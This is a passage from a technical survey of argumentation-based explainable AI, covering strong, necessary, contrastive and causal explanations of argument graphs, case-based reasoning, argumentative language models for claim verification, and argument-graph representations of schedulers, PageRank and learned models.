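The simplest alternative to a set of arguments is a sub-graph, which keeps the arrows between them. For the loan, it would show *a*, *b* and *c*, with the arrows from *c* to *b* and from *b* to *a*. The applicant can then see the objection and the argument that defeated it.

Sub-graphs also let us test how robust an explanation is. In *Strong Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, Ulbricht and Wallner call a set of arguments a *strong explanation* if the topic remains acceptable in every sub-graph that contains the set, whichever of the graph's other arguments are included.

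In the loan example, the bank's policy *f* of overlooking a customer's first two lapses attacks *b*, and *c* attacks *f*. The set {*a*, *f*} is a strong explanation for the loan because *f* defeats *b* if *c* is missing, and *c* defeats both *f* and *b* if it is present. In Ulbricht and Wallner's similar example, a debate about whether to hold a 2020 conference online, the environmental objection to one of the arguments for an online event also defeats the case for meeting in person.

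Every admissible set that contains the topic is a strong explanation, and a strong explanation can be smaller than any of these sets. But in the loan case, *f* is rejected in the full graph, so the strong explanation {*a*, *f*} includes a policy that had nothing to do with the actual decision. Ulbricht and Wallner also show that a smallest strong explanation can contain arguments that attack each other, because some are needed in one sub-graph and others in another. One person couldn't consistently hold all the arguments in such a set. Strong explanations are also harder to compute.

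### Necessary and sufficient arguments

People often want to know whether a reason was enough on its own, and whether the result depended on it. Borg and Bex define both ideas for argument graphs. They first keep only the arguments that directly or indirectly attack the topic or help defend it. A set of these arguments is *sufficient* for accepting the topic if it is conflict-free and defends both itself and the topic. An argument is *necessary* if no admissible set contains the topic without it.

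In the original loan graph, *c* is both sufficient and necessary. If we add *g*, "she has since repaid both sums in full", as a second attacker of *b*, then *c* and *g* are each sufficient and neither is necessary. Borg and Bex prove that the necessary arguments are exactly those that all the sufficient sets share. When two reasons are each enough, the sufficient sets may share no arguments, and the list of necessary arguments is then empty and useless as an explanation.

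Looking at the premises inside the arguments can help. If *c* and *g* both rely on the same bank statement, the statement is necessary even though neither argument is. Borg and Bex therefore look for shared premises before shared arguments. An applicant who knows this would take more care to keep the statement than to prepare both arguments.

They also define sufficiency and necessity for rejected arguments, which Fan and Toni's method can't explain when no admissible set contains them. If the graph has no *c*, the missed repayments are sufficient for refusing the loan, and also necessary, because the loan would be accepted without them. If the applicant had also given a false address, either objection would be sufficient and neither would be necessary.

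### Why this and not that?

A contrastive question names a *fact* and a *foil*, the thing that might have held instead. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (Borg and Bex, 2021) answers "why *a* and not *b*?" by finding what the explanation for accepting the fact, *a*, shares with the explanation for rejecting the foil, *b*. In the loan graph, *c* defends *a* and is also the attacker that *b* is not defended against, so *c* is the contrastive explanation.

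The value of this is clearer when a conclusion has several grounds. Borg and Bex adapt a system that the Dutch police use to help identify fraudulent web shops. In their example, somebody has complained about a shop with a suspicious web address. Withdrawing the complaint would stop an investigation, unless the police already know the owner. Having its address registered with the chamber of commerce would clear the shop, unless the registration was recently withdrawn.

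When the shop is judged fraudulent, both replies defend the judgement, so the ordinary explanation lists both. If an officer asks why the shop is fraudulent rather than cleared by its registration, the only shared reason is that the registration was withdrawn. If the officer asks why the withdrawn complaint didn't stop the case, the shared reason is that the police know the owner.

People often leave the foil unsaid, and many explanation methods have to guess it. An argument graph records which arguments conflict, so Borg and Bex can take the foil from the arguments that conflict with the fact. In the loan graph, "why did I get the loan?" would become "why did I get the loan, given the missed repayments?" That is a reasonable guess, but the applicant may have meant something else, such as why the bank lent her less than it lent her neighbour. The graph can't be used to answer that question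 unless it includes an argument about the neighbour.

### Changes that would reverse the result

An explanation can also describe what would have changed the result. Liu and colleagues describe two edits to the graph proposed by Chiaki Sakama. Adding an unattacked argument against an accepted argument causes it to be rejected, and deleting all the attacks on a rejected argument causes it to be accepted. In the loan graph, adding an unattacked argument against *c*, such as proof that the payment system worked, would cause the bank to refuse the loan.

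Alfano and colleagues keep the graph unchanged and compare the labellings it allows. They look for the labelling closest to the actual one that gives the topic a different label. This works when *c* and *e* attack each other, since under preferred semantics another labelling exists in which *e* wins and the loan fails. The method finds no alternative for the original loan graph, which has only one labelling, even though the loan plainly depended on *c*.

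Edits like Sakama's amount to the but-for test, which again fails when the policy *f* is in the graph. Philosophers call this *pre-emption*, where one cause produces the effect but another would have produced it if the first had been absent.

Liu and colleagues borrow their remedy from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causality. They turn the labelling rules into equations, one per argument, that compute each argument's label from its attackers' labels. They prove that the solutions to these equations are exactly the graph's complete labellings. To test whether an argument is a cause, they replace its equation with a fixed label and solve the rest again. This lets them force *c* to be out without adding an argument that attacks it.

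A set of labels is an actual cause of the topic's acceptance if it meets three conditions:

1. The labels and the topic's acceptance both hold in the actual labelling.
2. Some change to those labels leads to a solution in which the topic is no longer accepted, possibly while other arguments, called *witnesses*, stay fixed at their actual labels.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

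In the pre-emption example, *f* is the witness, and holding it at *out* lets the test identify *c* as an actual cause. If no witness is needed, the second condition reduces to the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause.

Witnesses don't help when *c* and *g* both attack *b* and neither has an attacker, because if *g* is held at its actual label, it stays in and still defeats *b*. But the method can also change several labels at once, and the loan fails if *c* and *g* are both out. They are therefore a joint cause, although neither is a cause by itself.

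The following table lists the arguments, besides *a* itself, that each method picks out in the three versions of the loan graph.

| Method | Only *c* attacks *b* | *c* and *f* attack *b*, and *c* attacks *f* | *c* and *g* attack *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest related admissible set | *c* | *c* | *c*, or *g* |
| Smallest strong explanation | *c* | *c*, or *f* | *c*, or *g* |
| Necessary arguments | *c* | *c* | none |
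| But-for test | *c* | none | none |
| Actual cause | *c* | *c* | *c* and *g* jointly |

Borg and Bex's definition identifies the necessary arguments correctly in the second column, where the but-for test fails. It uses the admissible sets of the unmodified graph, and *f* belongs to none of them. But their definition for rejected arguments involves deleting an argument, so it has the same weakness as the but-for test.

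Actual causes can also be more selective than defence. Suppose somebody argues that head office withdrew the policy *f*, and somebody else replies that head office has since reinstated it. The reply defends *f*, and *f* attacks *b*, so the reply indirectly defends *a*. By Fan and Toni's definition, {*a*, *c*} plus this reply is an explanation for the loan, although the policy doesn't apply to the applicant. Asking for a compact explanation removes the reply. The test for actual causes excludes it without that extra requirement, because changing the reply's label never affects *a* unless the label of *c* changes too.

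The theory comes from models without cycles, whose equations have one solution. Graphs with cycles can have several solutions, and Liu and colleagues count something as a cause if the topic is no longer accepted in at least one solution. They leave a stricter version, and conditions better suited to cycles, to later work.

### Explaining strengths

In a QBAF, almost every argument with a path to the topic raises or lowers the topic's strength a little, so there is rarely a sharp line between the arguments that matter and those that don't. One response is to score each argument's effect, and another is to ask what would have to change for the result to be different.

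Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, take the second approach. They start with a QBAF, a formula for computing strengths, and a set of *mutable* arguments, whose base scores may change. They also need a desired order, such as "approve" ending up stronger than "reject". A *strength-change explanation* is a set of new base scores for some of the mutable arguments that produces this order. The size of a change δ is the total distance that the base scores move:

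$$\lVert\delta\rVert=\sum_{x}\bigl|\delta(x)-\tau(x)\bigr|$$

Here τ(*x*) is the old base score of *x* and δ(*x*) the new one, and the sum runs over the arguments that change. An explanation is optimal if no other is smaller, and ε-approximate if no other is smaller by more than ε.

In the loan application without *c*, the bank refuses because *a* ends at 0.40 under DF-QuAD. The bank's threshold can be added to the graph as a separate argument with a fixed strength of 0.5 and no arrows, so that the desired order puts *a* above it. If only *d* is mutable, the weight of the applicant's income has to rise from 0.6 to just over 0.8. If only *b* is mutable, the weight of the missed repayments has to fall from 0.8 to just under 0.6. If *a*, *b* and *d* are all mutable, the smallest change is to raise the base score of *a* itself from 0.5 to just over 0.625. This means that she would have got the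 loan if the bank had been more willing to lend, which is correct but no use to her. Whether the explanation helps therefore depends largely on which arguments are mutable, and the definition leaves that choice to the designer.

Sometimes no such explanation exists. If the mutable arguments have no path to the arguments being compared, changing them has no effect on the comparison. If two applications have exactly the same attackers and supporters and their own base scores are fixed, no change elsewhere can put the weaker one ahead under DF-QuAD and other common formulas.

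Kampik and colleagues tested a step-by-step numerical search for explanations on artificial layered graphs of roughly 60 to 100 arguments, with 100 graphs for each of four layouts. The search always found a solution in graphs built to have one. When every argument was mutable, it failed on only one graph, and running it longer solved that case. When only some arguments were mutable, it sometimes failed, which doesn't prove that no solution existed. The search is difficult because the effect of a change can reverse as the change grows. For example, raising a base score by 0.1 may help the topic argument, while raising it by 0.11 hurts it. The search penalises a wrong order but not a large change, so it may return a bigger change than necessary.

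Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, bring the contrastive question to QBAFs. Given two topic arguments α and β, they score every other argument γ by its effect on α minus its effect on β:

$$\Phi_{\alpha\succeq\beta}(\gamma)=\phi_\alpha(\gamma)-\phi_\beta(\gamma)$$

The effect φ can be the change in strength when γ is removed, the sensitivity to a small change in γ's base score, or a Shapley-style average over many sub-graphs. Yin and colleagues prove that subtraction is the only way to combine the effects on α and β that meets a few reasonable requirements. For example, swapping α and β should reverse the score's sign, and the score for α over β should equal the score for α over a third topic plus the score for that topic over β.

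Their simplest example is a classifier that has to choose between a zebra, a horse and a tiger. Stripes support "zebra" and "tiger" and attack "horse". Being a herbivore supports "zebra" and "horse" and attacks "tiger". With every base score at 0.5, DF-QuAD gives "zebra" 0.875 and the other two 0.5. Removing either feature lowers "zebra" by 0.125, so the two features have the same ordinary score. A contrastive score separates them by subtracting a feature's effect on "horse" from its effect on "zebra". Stripes raise "zebra" by 0.125 and lower "horse" by 0.25, so their contrastive score is 0.375. Being a herbivore raises "zebra" by 0.125 and "horse" by 0.25, so its score is −0.125. When "zebra" is compared with "tiger" instead, the two scores swap.

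Yin and colleagues also tested the method on a neural network with a bias they had planted. They used COMPAS, a dataset of defendants with ratings of their risk of reoffending, and moved about 70% of the Black defendants rated low or medium risk up one category before training. They then represented the network as a QBAF. For one Black defendant rated medium, race had the smallest effect of the eight inputs on "medium" taken alone, but the largest on "medium" rather than "low". Across 141 defendants whose rating would have dropped from medium to low if their race alone had been different, the average rank of race rose from 5.16 to 2.62, where 1 is the most influential. Comparing the two ratings therefore made a known bias easier to see, but the test didn't measure how often race would rank highly for people whose rating didn't depend on it.

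## How do systems explain themselves when they decide by argument?

Dispute trees and tests for causes show why an argument is accepted in a graph. They explain a bank's decision only if the bank used that graph to decide. Some systems decide this way, including classifiers that argue from past cases and language models that write arguments for and against a claim. In these systems, the explanation is supposed to be the decision procedure itself. Vassiliades and colleagues write that argumentation can show "step by step" how an AI system reaches a decision, but whether it does depends largely on where the arguments come from.

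### Arguing from past cases

Lawyers often argue that a new case should go the same way as an old one, and their opponents reply by pointing to a difference. Čyras, Satoh and Toni, in *Explanation for Case-Based Reasoning via Abstract Argumentation*, study a method with the same pattern, AA-CBR (abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning). Each past case is a set of factors with an outcome. The method has five steps:

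1. Turn every past case into an argument for its outcome.
2. Add a default argument, which is an imaginary case with no factors and the outcome to fall back on.
3. Draw an attack from one case to another if their outcomes differ and the attacker has all the other's factors and at least one more. The attacker is then an exception to the case it attacks. If a third case with the attacker's outcome lies between the two, leave the attack out, because the closer case already makes the point.
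4. Add the new case, and let it attack every past case that has a factor the new one lacks. Those cases are irrelevant to it.
5. Compute the grounded extension. If it contains the default argument, the new case gets the default outcome, and otherwise it gets the opposite one.

Suppose the bank refuses loans by default and has three cases on file:

- Case 1: stable income. The bank granted the loan.
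- Case 2: stable income and missed payments. The bank refused.
- Case 3: stable income, missed payments and a bank error that caused them. The bank granted the loan.

Case 1 attacks the default, Case 2 attacks Case 1, and Case 3 attacks Case 2. Case 3 doesn't also attack the default, because Case 1 has the same outcome and is closer to it. The table shows which arguments are in and out for four new applicants.

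| Argument | Income, missed payments, bank error | Income, missed payments | Income only | Missed payments, bank error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 3 (grant) | in | out | out | out |
| Case 2 (refuse) | out | in | out | out |
| Case 1 (grant) | in | out | in | out |
| Default (refuse) | out | in | out | in |
| Decision | grant | refuse | grant | refuse |

The applicant in the first column has every factor on file, so her case attacks nothing. Case 3 therefore defeats Case 2, which leaves Case 1 to defeat the default. The applicant in the second column can't point to a bank error, so his case defeats Case 3. Case 2 then defeats Case 1, and the default stands.

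The applicant's explanation is a short dispute. The bank refuses by default, and he replies that it lent to somebody else with a stable income. The bank answers that it refused a customer who had a stable income but had missed payments. He cites Case 3, where the bank lent to such a customer anyway, and the bank replies that its own error caused that customer's missed payments but not his. Nobody had to decide by hand which argument attacks which, because the attacks follow from the records.

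The records can still contain poor reasons. The applicant in the last column has no stable income, so all three cases are irrelevant to her and the system refuses her only because refusal is the default. Another weakness, noted in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025), is that AA-CBR ignores which side a factor favours. If the only case on file were a loan to someone whose one recorded factor was a missed payment, the method would lend to the next applicant who had missed a payment and refuse one who hadn't.

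A single wrong record can also decide a case. If a clerk had entered Case 3 as a refusal, nothing would attack Case 2, and every applicant with a bank error would lose. *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (2021) examines how well the method tolerates this kind of noise.

Correct records can also cause trouble if the bank files the method's own decisions. Suppose the file holds Cases 1 and 2, plus a loan to somebody whose only factor was a guarantor and a refusal to somebody whose guarantor was bankrupt. A woman with a stable income, missed payments and a solvent guarantor applies, and gets the loan because of her guarantor. A man with the same factors but a bankrupt guarantor is refused. But if the bank files her case before it considers his, he gets the loan. Her case is now an exception to Case 2, so it removes the objection about missed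 payments, and his stable income wins under Case 1. His guarantor's bankruptcy makes no difference, because no refusal on file has all her factors plus a bankrupt guarantor.

A system is cautiously monotonic if saving its own conclusions doesn't change its later answers. *Cautious Monotonicity in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (2020) examines this property for AA-CBR. *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023) experiments with a "cumulative" version of the method that avoids such changes.

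All of this assumes that somebody has already listed the factors. The 2023 report describes an attempt to learn what makes a case relevant. In its welfare eligibility example, the features come from the splits of a decision tree and concern things like age, contributions paid and capital. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) extends AA-CBR to images by first using a neural network to pick out the objects in them. Both steps let the method handle messier data, but when a neural network supplies the factors, the dispute over precedents can be clear even if the factors are wrong.

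*Explanations by arbitrated argumentative dispute* (Čyras, Birch and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to cases that pass through stages, and used it to explain why bills did or didn't get through the UK Parliament. Its explanations use features unrelated to a bill's content. The 2021 paper on noise tolerance calls this work useful for both predicting and explaining the passage of bills. Čyras and colleagues list it in their survey as an intrinsic approach, which is right for the prediction, since the argument graph produces it. But the graph played no part in Parliament's decisions. Members may vote for a bill because of its content, so an explanation that leaves out content could fit the record very well and still miss their reasons.

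Data-empowered argumentation, which Oana Cocarascu and colleagues published in 2020, uses a similar method for a range of yes-or-no classification tasks. Its cases can be unstructured, such as a piece of text, whereas the bills had to be described as lists of categories. Both methods draw their explanations from dispute trees like the one for the refused applicant.

Recommender systems more often build their arguments from rules. In 2014 Briguez and colleagues built a film recommender on defeasible logic programming (DeLP). It constructs arguments for and against suggesting a film and uses a comparison criterion to settle conflicts between them, so it can work with incomplete or contradictory information. In the example that the Čyras survey reproduces, the system doesn't recommend *Hulk* to a user named Ana because an undefeated counterargument attacks its argument for the film. The two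 arguments would show Ana what counted against *Hulk*, but she would also need the comparison criterion to see why that argument won.

### Language models that write the arguments

AA-CBR needs factors and DeLP needs rules. A large language model (LLM) can write arguments on almost any subject without either. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use this ability in a design they call argumentative LLMs, or ArgLLMs. The model supplies the arguments, and a formula decides whether a claim is true:

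1. **Write.** A prompt asks the model for one short argument supporting the claim and another attacking it. The model may decline if it finds no convincing one. A deeper version then asks for a supporter and an attacker of each of these arguments, which makes seven arguments including the claim.
2. **Score.** Another prompt asks the same model how confident it is, from 0% to 100%, that each argument is valid and bears on its target. These numbers become the base scores in a QBAF. The claim itself starts either at a neutral 0.5 or at the model's own confidence in it.
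3. **Compute.** The DF-QuAD formula gives the claim a final strength, and the system answers "true" if that is above 0.5.

In an ArgLLM, the formula guarantees that the answer follows from the reasons given. The usual alternative, chain-of-thought prompting, has a model write out its reasoning before it answers, but the answer may not follow from that reasoning.

Freedman and colleagues illustrate the method with the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument scores 0.85, the attacking one 0.70, and the claim ends at 0.75. Under DF-QuAD, the claim must have started at about 0.71. The two arguments together moved it by 0.04, so most of the final score came from the model's initial estimate.

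The accuracy results fit this. Freedman and colleagues built three sets of 500 claims, half true and half false, from existing question sets. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim needs several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. They tested seven models, mostly small and from 2023 and 2024. This table averages the results over the seven models, with the argument graphs at the shallower depth.

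| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72.4% | 66.4% | 60.4% |
| Model's stated confidence in the claim | 72.4% | 65.4% | 59.1% |
| Chain-of-thought | 74.3% | 67.7% | 62.3% |
| Argument graph, claim starts at 0.5 | 66.6% | 59.6% | 55.1% |
| Argument graph, claim starts at model's confidence | 73.6% | 66.1% | 58.1% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform about as well as chain-of-thought and also explain their decisions faithfully. That is fair for the last row, but its accuracy is also within about a point of the second row's, where the model outputs its confidence without writing any arguments. When the arguments alone determine the answer, in the fourth row, accuracy is four to six points lower than in the second row. Deeper graphs made little difference. With GPT-4o, a stronger model that they tried only on MedClaim,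 direct questions and chain-of-thought both reached 85%, and the best argument graph reached 83%.

*ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) takes its arguments from documents instead. It builds on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with the question. ArgRAG treats each passage as an argument with a base score of 0.5. The model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and the system drops the irrelevant ones. It then prompts the model again to identify which of the remaining passages support or contradict each other. These relations run both ways, so the graph contains cycles. ArgRAG calculates the arguments' strengths with the quadratic energy formula, adjusting them all gradually until they settle.

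In ArgRAG's example, two passages support the claim that coffee improves cognitive performance and one contradicts it. After accounting for how the passages affect one another, the supporting passages have strengths of 0.52 and 0.61, the opposing passage has 0.39, and the claim has 0.67. ArgRAG can explain in one sentence that it accepts the claim because of the strongest supporting passage, despite the strongest opposing one.

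Zhu and colleagues tested the system on PubHealth, a set of public health claims checked against Wikipedia, and RAGuard, a set of claims by US presidential candidates checked against Reddit discussions. With GPT-4.1-mini and ten passages per claim, the results were:

| Method | PubHealth | RAGuard |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 83.8% | 72.5% |
| Plain RAG | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| RAG with chain-of-thought | 64.7% | 71.9% |
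| ArgRAG | 89.8% | 80.4% |

ArgRAG was the most accurate method with all three models Zhu and colleagues tested, although with GPT-3.5 on PubHealth it beat the model without retrieval by only about a point. Nearly all the other retrieval methods did worse than no retrieval, so a system that merely ignored bad passages would have scored well. ArgRAG does ignore them, and it queries the model directly if it finds every passage irrelevant. But a rival method that also instructed the model to disregard irrelevant passages gained little. ArgRAG's accuracy also rose when the relations between passages were added, which suggests that the graph helped.

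### Re-tests and trained successors

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, from November 2026, tested both systems again with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One part used 2,186 questions about real debates and discussions, such as which side won or whether a reply changed somebody's mind. ArgLLMs got 65.7% right, against 74.4% for direct questions and 75.6% for chain-of-thought. The test was hard for ArgLLMs because every claim started at 0.5, which was already the weaker setting in 2024, and because the model had to produce its own arguments about debates that already contained many.

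ArgRAG was tested on a task much closer to its purpose, checking claims against retrieved documents, but it scored 3 to 16 points below plain RAG on all three data sets. Part of the reason may be that the newer model made better use of documents. On AVeriTeC, plain RAG raised accuracy from 68% to 78%, which left ArgRAG fewer errors to correct. This can't be the whole explanation, because on CONFACT plain RAG gave no benefit and ArgRAG still scored 8 to 10 points below it.

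The same paper proposes a method for debates, Qnt-Arg, which writes an argument from each speaker's point of view. It reached 78.4% accuracy, 1.4 points above the best method without arguments. Its accuracy also depends on the claim's base score, which is set by a separate "decision model" that gives probabilities for fixed answers. If the claim starts at 0.5 instead, accuracy falls to about 75%. When the decision model's confidence was at least 80%, the arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. They helped most when its confidence was low. The formula does seem to help, because accuracy was only 75.1% when a language model judged the same graph and scores instead.

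Training is another response to weak arguments. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* trains a model to assign base scores that lead to correct verdicts. Each training claim has a target strength of 1 if true, 0 if false and 0.5 if uncertain. The system computes the claim's strength with DF-QuAD, then works backwards through the formula to adjust the scores. Claims always start at 0.5, so their final strength depends only on the arguments.

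With Qwen3-8B, untrained argument graphs got 58.5% on a set of 750 claims, compared with 63.5% when the model was asked directly. A trained scorer raised the graphs' result to 67.7%, slightly above the 65.9% of a model trained to answer directly. On AVeriTeC, using a measure that weights the three answers equally, the best trained scorer got 47.1% and the best direct method got 48.5%. Training the model to write better arguments helped much less than training the scorer.

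Training can make a base score better at producing the right verdict but a worse guide to how good the argument is. This matters for explanation because a reader would naturally take the score as a guide to quality. The untrained model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with a ranking of arguments from strong to weak, compared with 0.71 for the most accurate trained scorer. Extra training on ranking and consistency raised the correlation to 0.92 but cut accuracy on the 750 claims to 58.4%. The same extra training did not reduce accuracy on AVeriTeC.

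*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) presents ArgEval, a system that reduces computation by building graphs from policy documents and reusing them, so the model doesn't have to argue each case from scratch. In tests with gpt-oss-20b, an adaptation of ArgLLMs used about 80 million input tokens (the chunks of text a model reads), compared with 17 million for the plain model and between 1 and 4 million for ArgEval. ArgEval's best version scored 0.85 on one performance measure, compared with 0.88 for the plain model. Other versions did considerably worse, one of them scoring as low as 0.44. A reusable graph also helps with explanation, because an expert could check it once before anybody relies on it.

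### How much of the decision can a reader check?

These systems differ in which parts of a decision come from an opaque model.

| System | Where the arguments come from | Where relations and weights come from | What produces the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-CBR | recorded cases | the recorded factors and outcomes | grounded semantics |
| Film recommender | rules that allow exceptions | a comparison criterion | DeLP |
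| ArgLLMs | a language model | the same language model | DF-QuAD |
| ArgRAG | retrieved documents | a language model labels relations, and every base score is 0.5 | quadratic energy |
| Inference-time argumentation | a language model | a trained scorer | DF-QuAD |
| Qlt-Arg | retrieved documents | models label conflicts and rate credibility | a language model |

Qlt-Arg, in the last row, is the November 2026 paper's method for checking claims against documents. When two passages conflict, the more credible one attacks the other, and the grounded extension determines which passages are accepted. A language model then reads all the passages, their credibility scores and the list of accepted passages, and gives the verdict. In its best settings, this method beat plain RAG and ArgRAG on all three data sets. But the graph no longer determines the verdict, since the model can disregard it, so the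 method loses the guarantee that made the argument graph attractive. In 73% to 94% of the cases with ten passages, the grounded extension contained every passage, so the list of accepted passages gave the model no extra information.

For the other five systems, a reader with the graph and the rule can recompute the verdict. Freedman and colleagues compare this to a decision tree, whose rules faithfully explain what it computes. The comparison works for the final step, but a decision tree applies its rules to facts about the input that a reader can look up, such as whether the applicant missed a payment. DF-QuAD uses only scores and relations. Replacing the text of the supporting argument about Kepler with gibberish would not change the verdict if the score stayed at 0.85. The words affect the verdict only through the score, and the graph doesn't show why the model assigned 0.85 rather than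 0.6.

In tests of inference-time argumentation, the untrained model's scores for paraphrases of the same argument had an average variance of 0.013, or a typical spread of about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. A spread that large can change a close decision. Training roughly halved the variance.

The claim's base score is even harder to defend as an explanation. ArgLLMs and Qnt-Arg both do best when this score comes from a model's confidence, which no arguments support. Under DF-QuAD, a claim that starts at 0.9 stays above 0.5 unless the attacking force exceeds the supporting force by more than 0.44. A reader who sees a claim with an argument on each side may think the arguments decided the verdict, when the base score had almost determined it before the model wrote them.

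*ART* (2026) criticizes ArgLLMs for often using one model family both to write arguments and to score them, which can lead the model to favor its own arguments. In ART, a separate model judges every pairing of a supporting argument with an attacking one. This may reduce the bias, but it replaces a formula that anyone can recompute with more judgments from an opaque model. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* by Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) keeps the formula and proposes linking every argument to the passage it came from, so that people can catch invented evidence. ArgRAG already comes close to this because its arguments are the passages themselves. However, its retrieval step remains opaque, as *Neurosymbolic Retrievers for Retrieval-augmented Generation* (2026) notes, so a reader can't tell why the search returned these passages. ArgRAG also gives every passage the same base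 score, whether it comes from a careful study or a careless one.

Even so, the graph lets readers see mistakes that they would miss in the answer alone. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, the model Mixtral wrongly judged a claim false because it gave a score of 0.9 to an attacking argument that contained an obvious fallacy. A reader can find the fallacy in the graph, and lowering the score to 0.5 reverses the verdict. But the graph doesn't show why Mixtral rated the argument so highly, or whether it will do the same with the next claim.

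## Can an argument graph faithfully represent a model that does not argue?

An ArgLLM writes arguments that a reader can check, but a scheduling program, a ranking algorithm or a neural network trained on loan records does not, so a researcher has to decide which of its parts to treat as arguments and which links to treat as attacks or supports. The exact graphs in the Čyras survey all represent systems that people had already written down. For learned models, researchers have mostly settled for approximations. An exact graph of a neural network is easy to define but far too large to read.

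### Schedules and web pages

Čyras, Letsios and colleagues (2018), in *Argumentation for Explainable Scheduling (Full Paper with Proofs)*, start from a standard scheduling problem. A hospital assigns each job, whose length is known, to one of several interchangeable nurses. Each nurse does her jobs one after another, and the hospital wants the longest shift to be as short as possible. An optimisation program can find a good schedule, but it doesn't show a nurse why she can't hand one of her jobs to a colleague.

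The method creates an argument $a_{i,j}$ for every possible assignment of a nurse *i* to a job *j*. Two arguments attack each other if they assign the same job to different nurses. The method uses stable semantics, under which the accepted arguments must not attack one another and must attack every argument left out. A set is stable exactly when it gives each job one nurse, because a job with two nurses would make two accepted arguments attack each other, and a job with no nurse would leave its arguments unattacked by any accepted argument. With two nurses and two jobs, there are four stable sets, one for each way of assigning the jobs. Grounded semantics would not help, because every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty.

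When a schedule is impossible, the explanation is the part of the definition that it fails. If one of the schedule's arguments attacks another, two nurses have the same job. If the schedule doesn't attack an outside argument, nobody has the job in that argument. The software puts the nurse and job numbers into a fixed sentence, such as "job 2 is not scheduled".

A different graph deals with schedules that are possible but wasteful, and its attacks depend on the schedule in question. Suppose jobs 1 and 3 take an hour each and job 2 takes two hours. Nurse 1 does jobs 1 and 2, and nurse 2 does job 3, so their shifts last three hours and one hour. The method makes two checks on the nurse with the longest shift:

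- **Would moving one of her jobs help?** Giving job 1 to nurse 2 produces two shifts of two hours. The method therefore deletes the attack from $a_{1,1}$ to $a_{2,1}$. The schedule no longer attacks $a_{2,1}$, so it isn't stable, and the software reports that moving job 1 to nurse 2 would shorten the longest shift.
- **Would swapping two jobs help?** Exchanging jobs 2 and 3 also produces two shifts of two hours. The method adds an attack from $a_{2,3}$ to $a_{1,2}$. Both arguments are in the schedule, so it now conflicts with itself, and the software reports the swap.

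People can also fix some decisions in advance. If nurse 2 isn't qualified for job 2, $a_{2,2}$ attacks itself, so no conflict-free set can contain it. If nurse 1 has to do job 1, the method deletes every attack on $a_{1,1}$.

Čyras and colleagues prove that an explanation of this kind exists exactly when the schedule breaks one of the conditions, and that a computer can find it quickly. As with Fan's planning graphs, the proof doesn't cover the program that produced the schedule. The method also does the arithmetic on shift lengths outside the graph, then edits the attacks to match.

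The conditions also don't guarantee the shortest possible schedule, which a hospital might want. Suppose nurse 1 has two three-hour jobs and nurse 2 has four one-hour jobs, so their shifts last six and four hours. Moving a three-hour job to nurse 2 makes the schedule longer, and swapping it for a one-hour job only reverses the shift lengths. The schedule therefore passes both checks and counts as efficient in the graph. But exchanging one three-hour job for two one-hour jobs would let both nurses finish in five hours. Čyras and colleagues chose the weaker standard because no fast method can check that an arbitrary schedule is the best possible unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation (with Appendix)* (2025) builds on the same graphs to explain how jobs are divided among operators.

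PageRank, which has each web page share its score among the pages it links to, can also be represented exactly by an argument graph. Albini, Baroni and colleagues show in *PageRank as an Argumentation Semantics* that treating pages as arguments and links as supports violates some properties that a semantics should generally have. It also doesn't show why B's score falls when page A, which already links to B, adds a link to C, since B still has the same supporter. Their repaired graph includes attacks as well as supports and treats the links themselves as arguments, so a reader can see A's two links competing for A's score. *Interpreting and explaining pagerank through argumentation semantics*, by the same team, argues that this makes PageRank easier to explain. That is plausible for three pages, but on the real web a page's score can depend on an enormous number of links.

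### Reading relations off a model's behaviour

With learned models, nobody has written down the constraints. Rago describes a general method, which his group calls forging, for getting a graph out of such a model. In ordinary argumentation, one starts with attacks and supports and computes strengths. Forging goes the other way. The model already contains numbers, such as predicted ratings or the activity of neurons, and the researcher treats these as strengths and works out which relations would make sense of them:

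1. Choose which parts of the model could be arguments, and which links between them could be relations.
2. Take a property that a sensible semantics should have, and turn it into a test. For example, making a supporter stronger should make its target stronger. The reversed version draws a support wherever raising one quantity in the model raises another, and an attack wherever raising it lowers the other.
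3. Apply the test to every link. Draw the relation if the link passes, and leave the link out if it doesn't.

Suppose a bank's classifier scores applicants higher as their income rises, but only up to some level, above which more income counts as a sign of fraud. Over the whole range, income passes neither the test for support nor the test for attack, so the graph would omit it even though the classifier relies on it. Testing small changes to a single applicant's income would find a relation, but it might be support for one applicant and attack for another.

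Two recommender systems use graphs of this sort. In their survey, Čyras and colleagues describe how the 2018 system by Rago, Cocarascu and Toni predicts a rating by passing numbers along connections between items, such as films, and their aspects, such as actors and genres. The graph represents a connection as an attack, a support or a "neutraliser", which pulls a rating towards the middle of the scale, if it meets the conditions for that relation. A 2020 system offers a wider range of explanations but uses only attacks and supports. Either graph can show that a favourite actor counted in favour of a film and a disliked genre against it, but neither reproduces the whole calculation.

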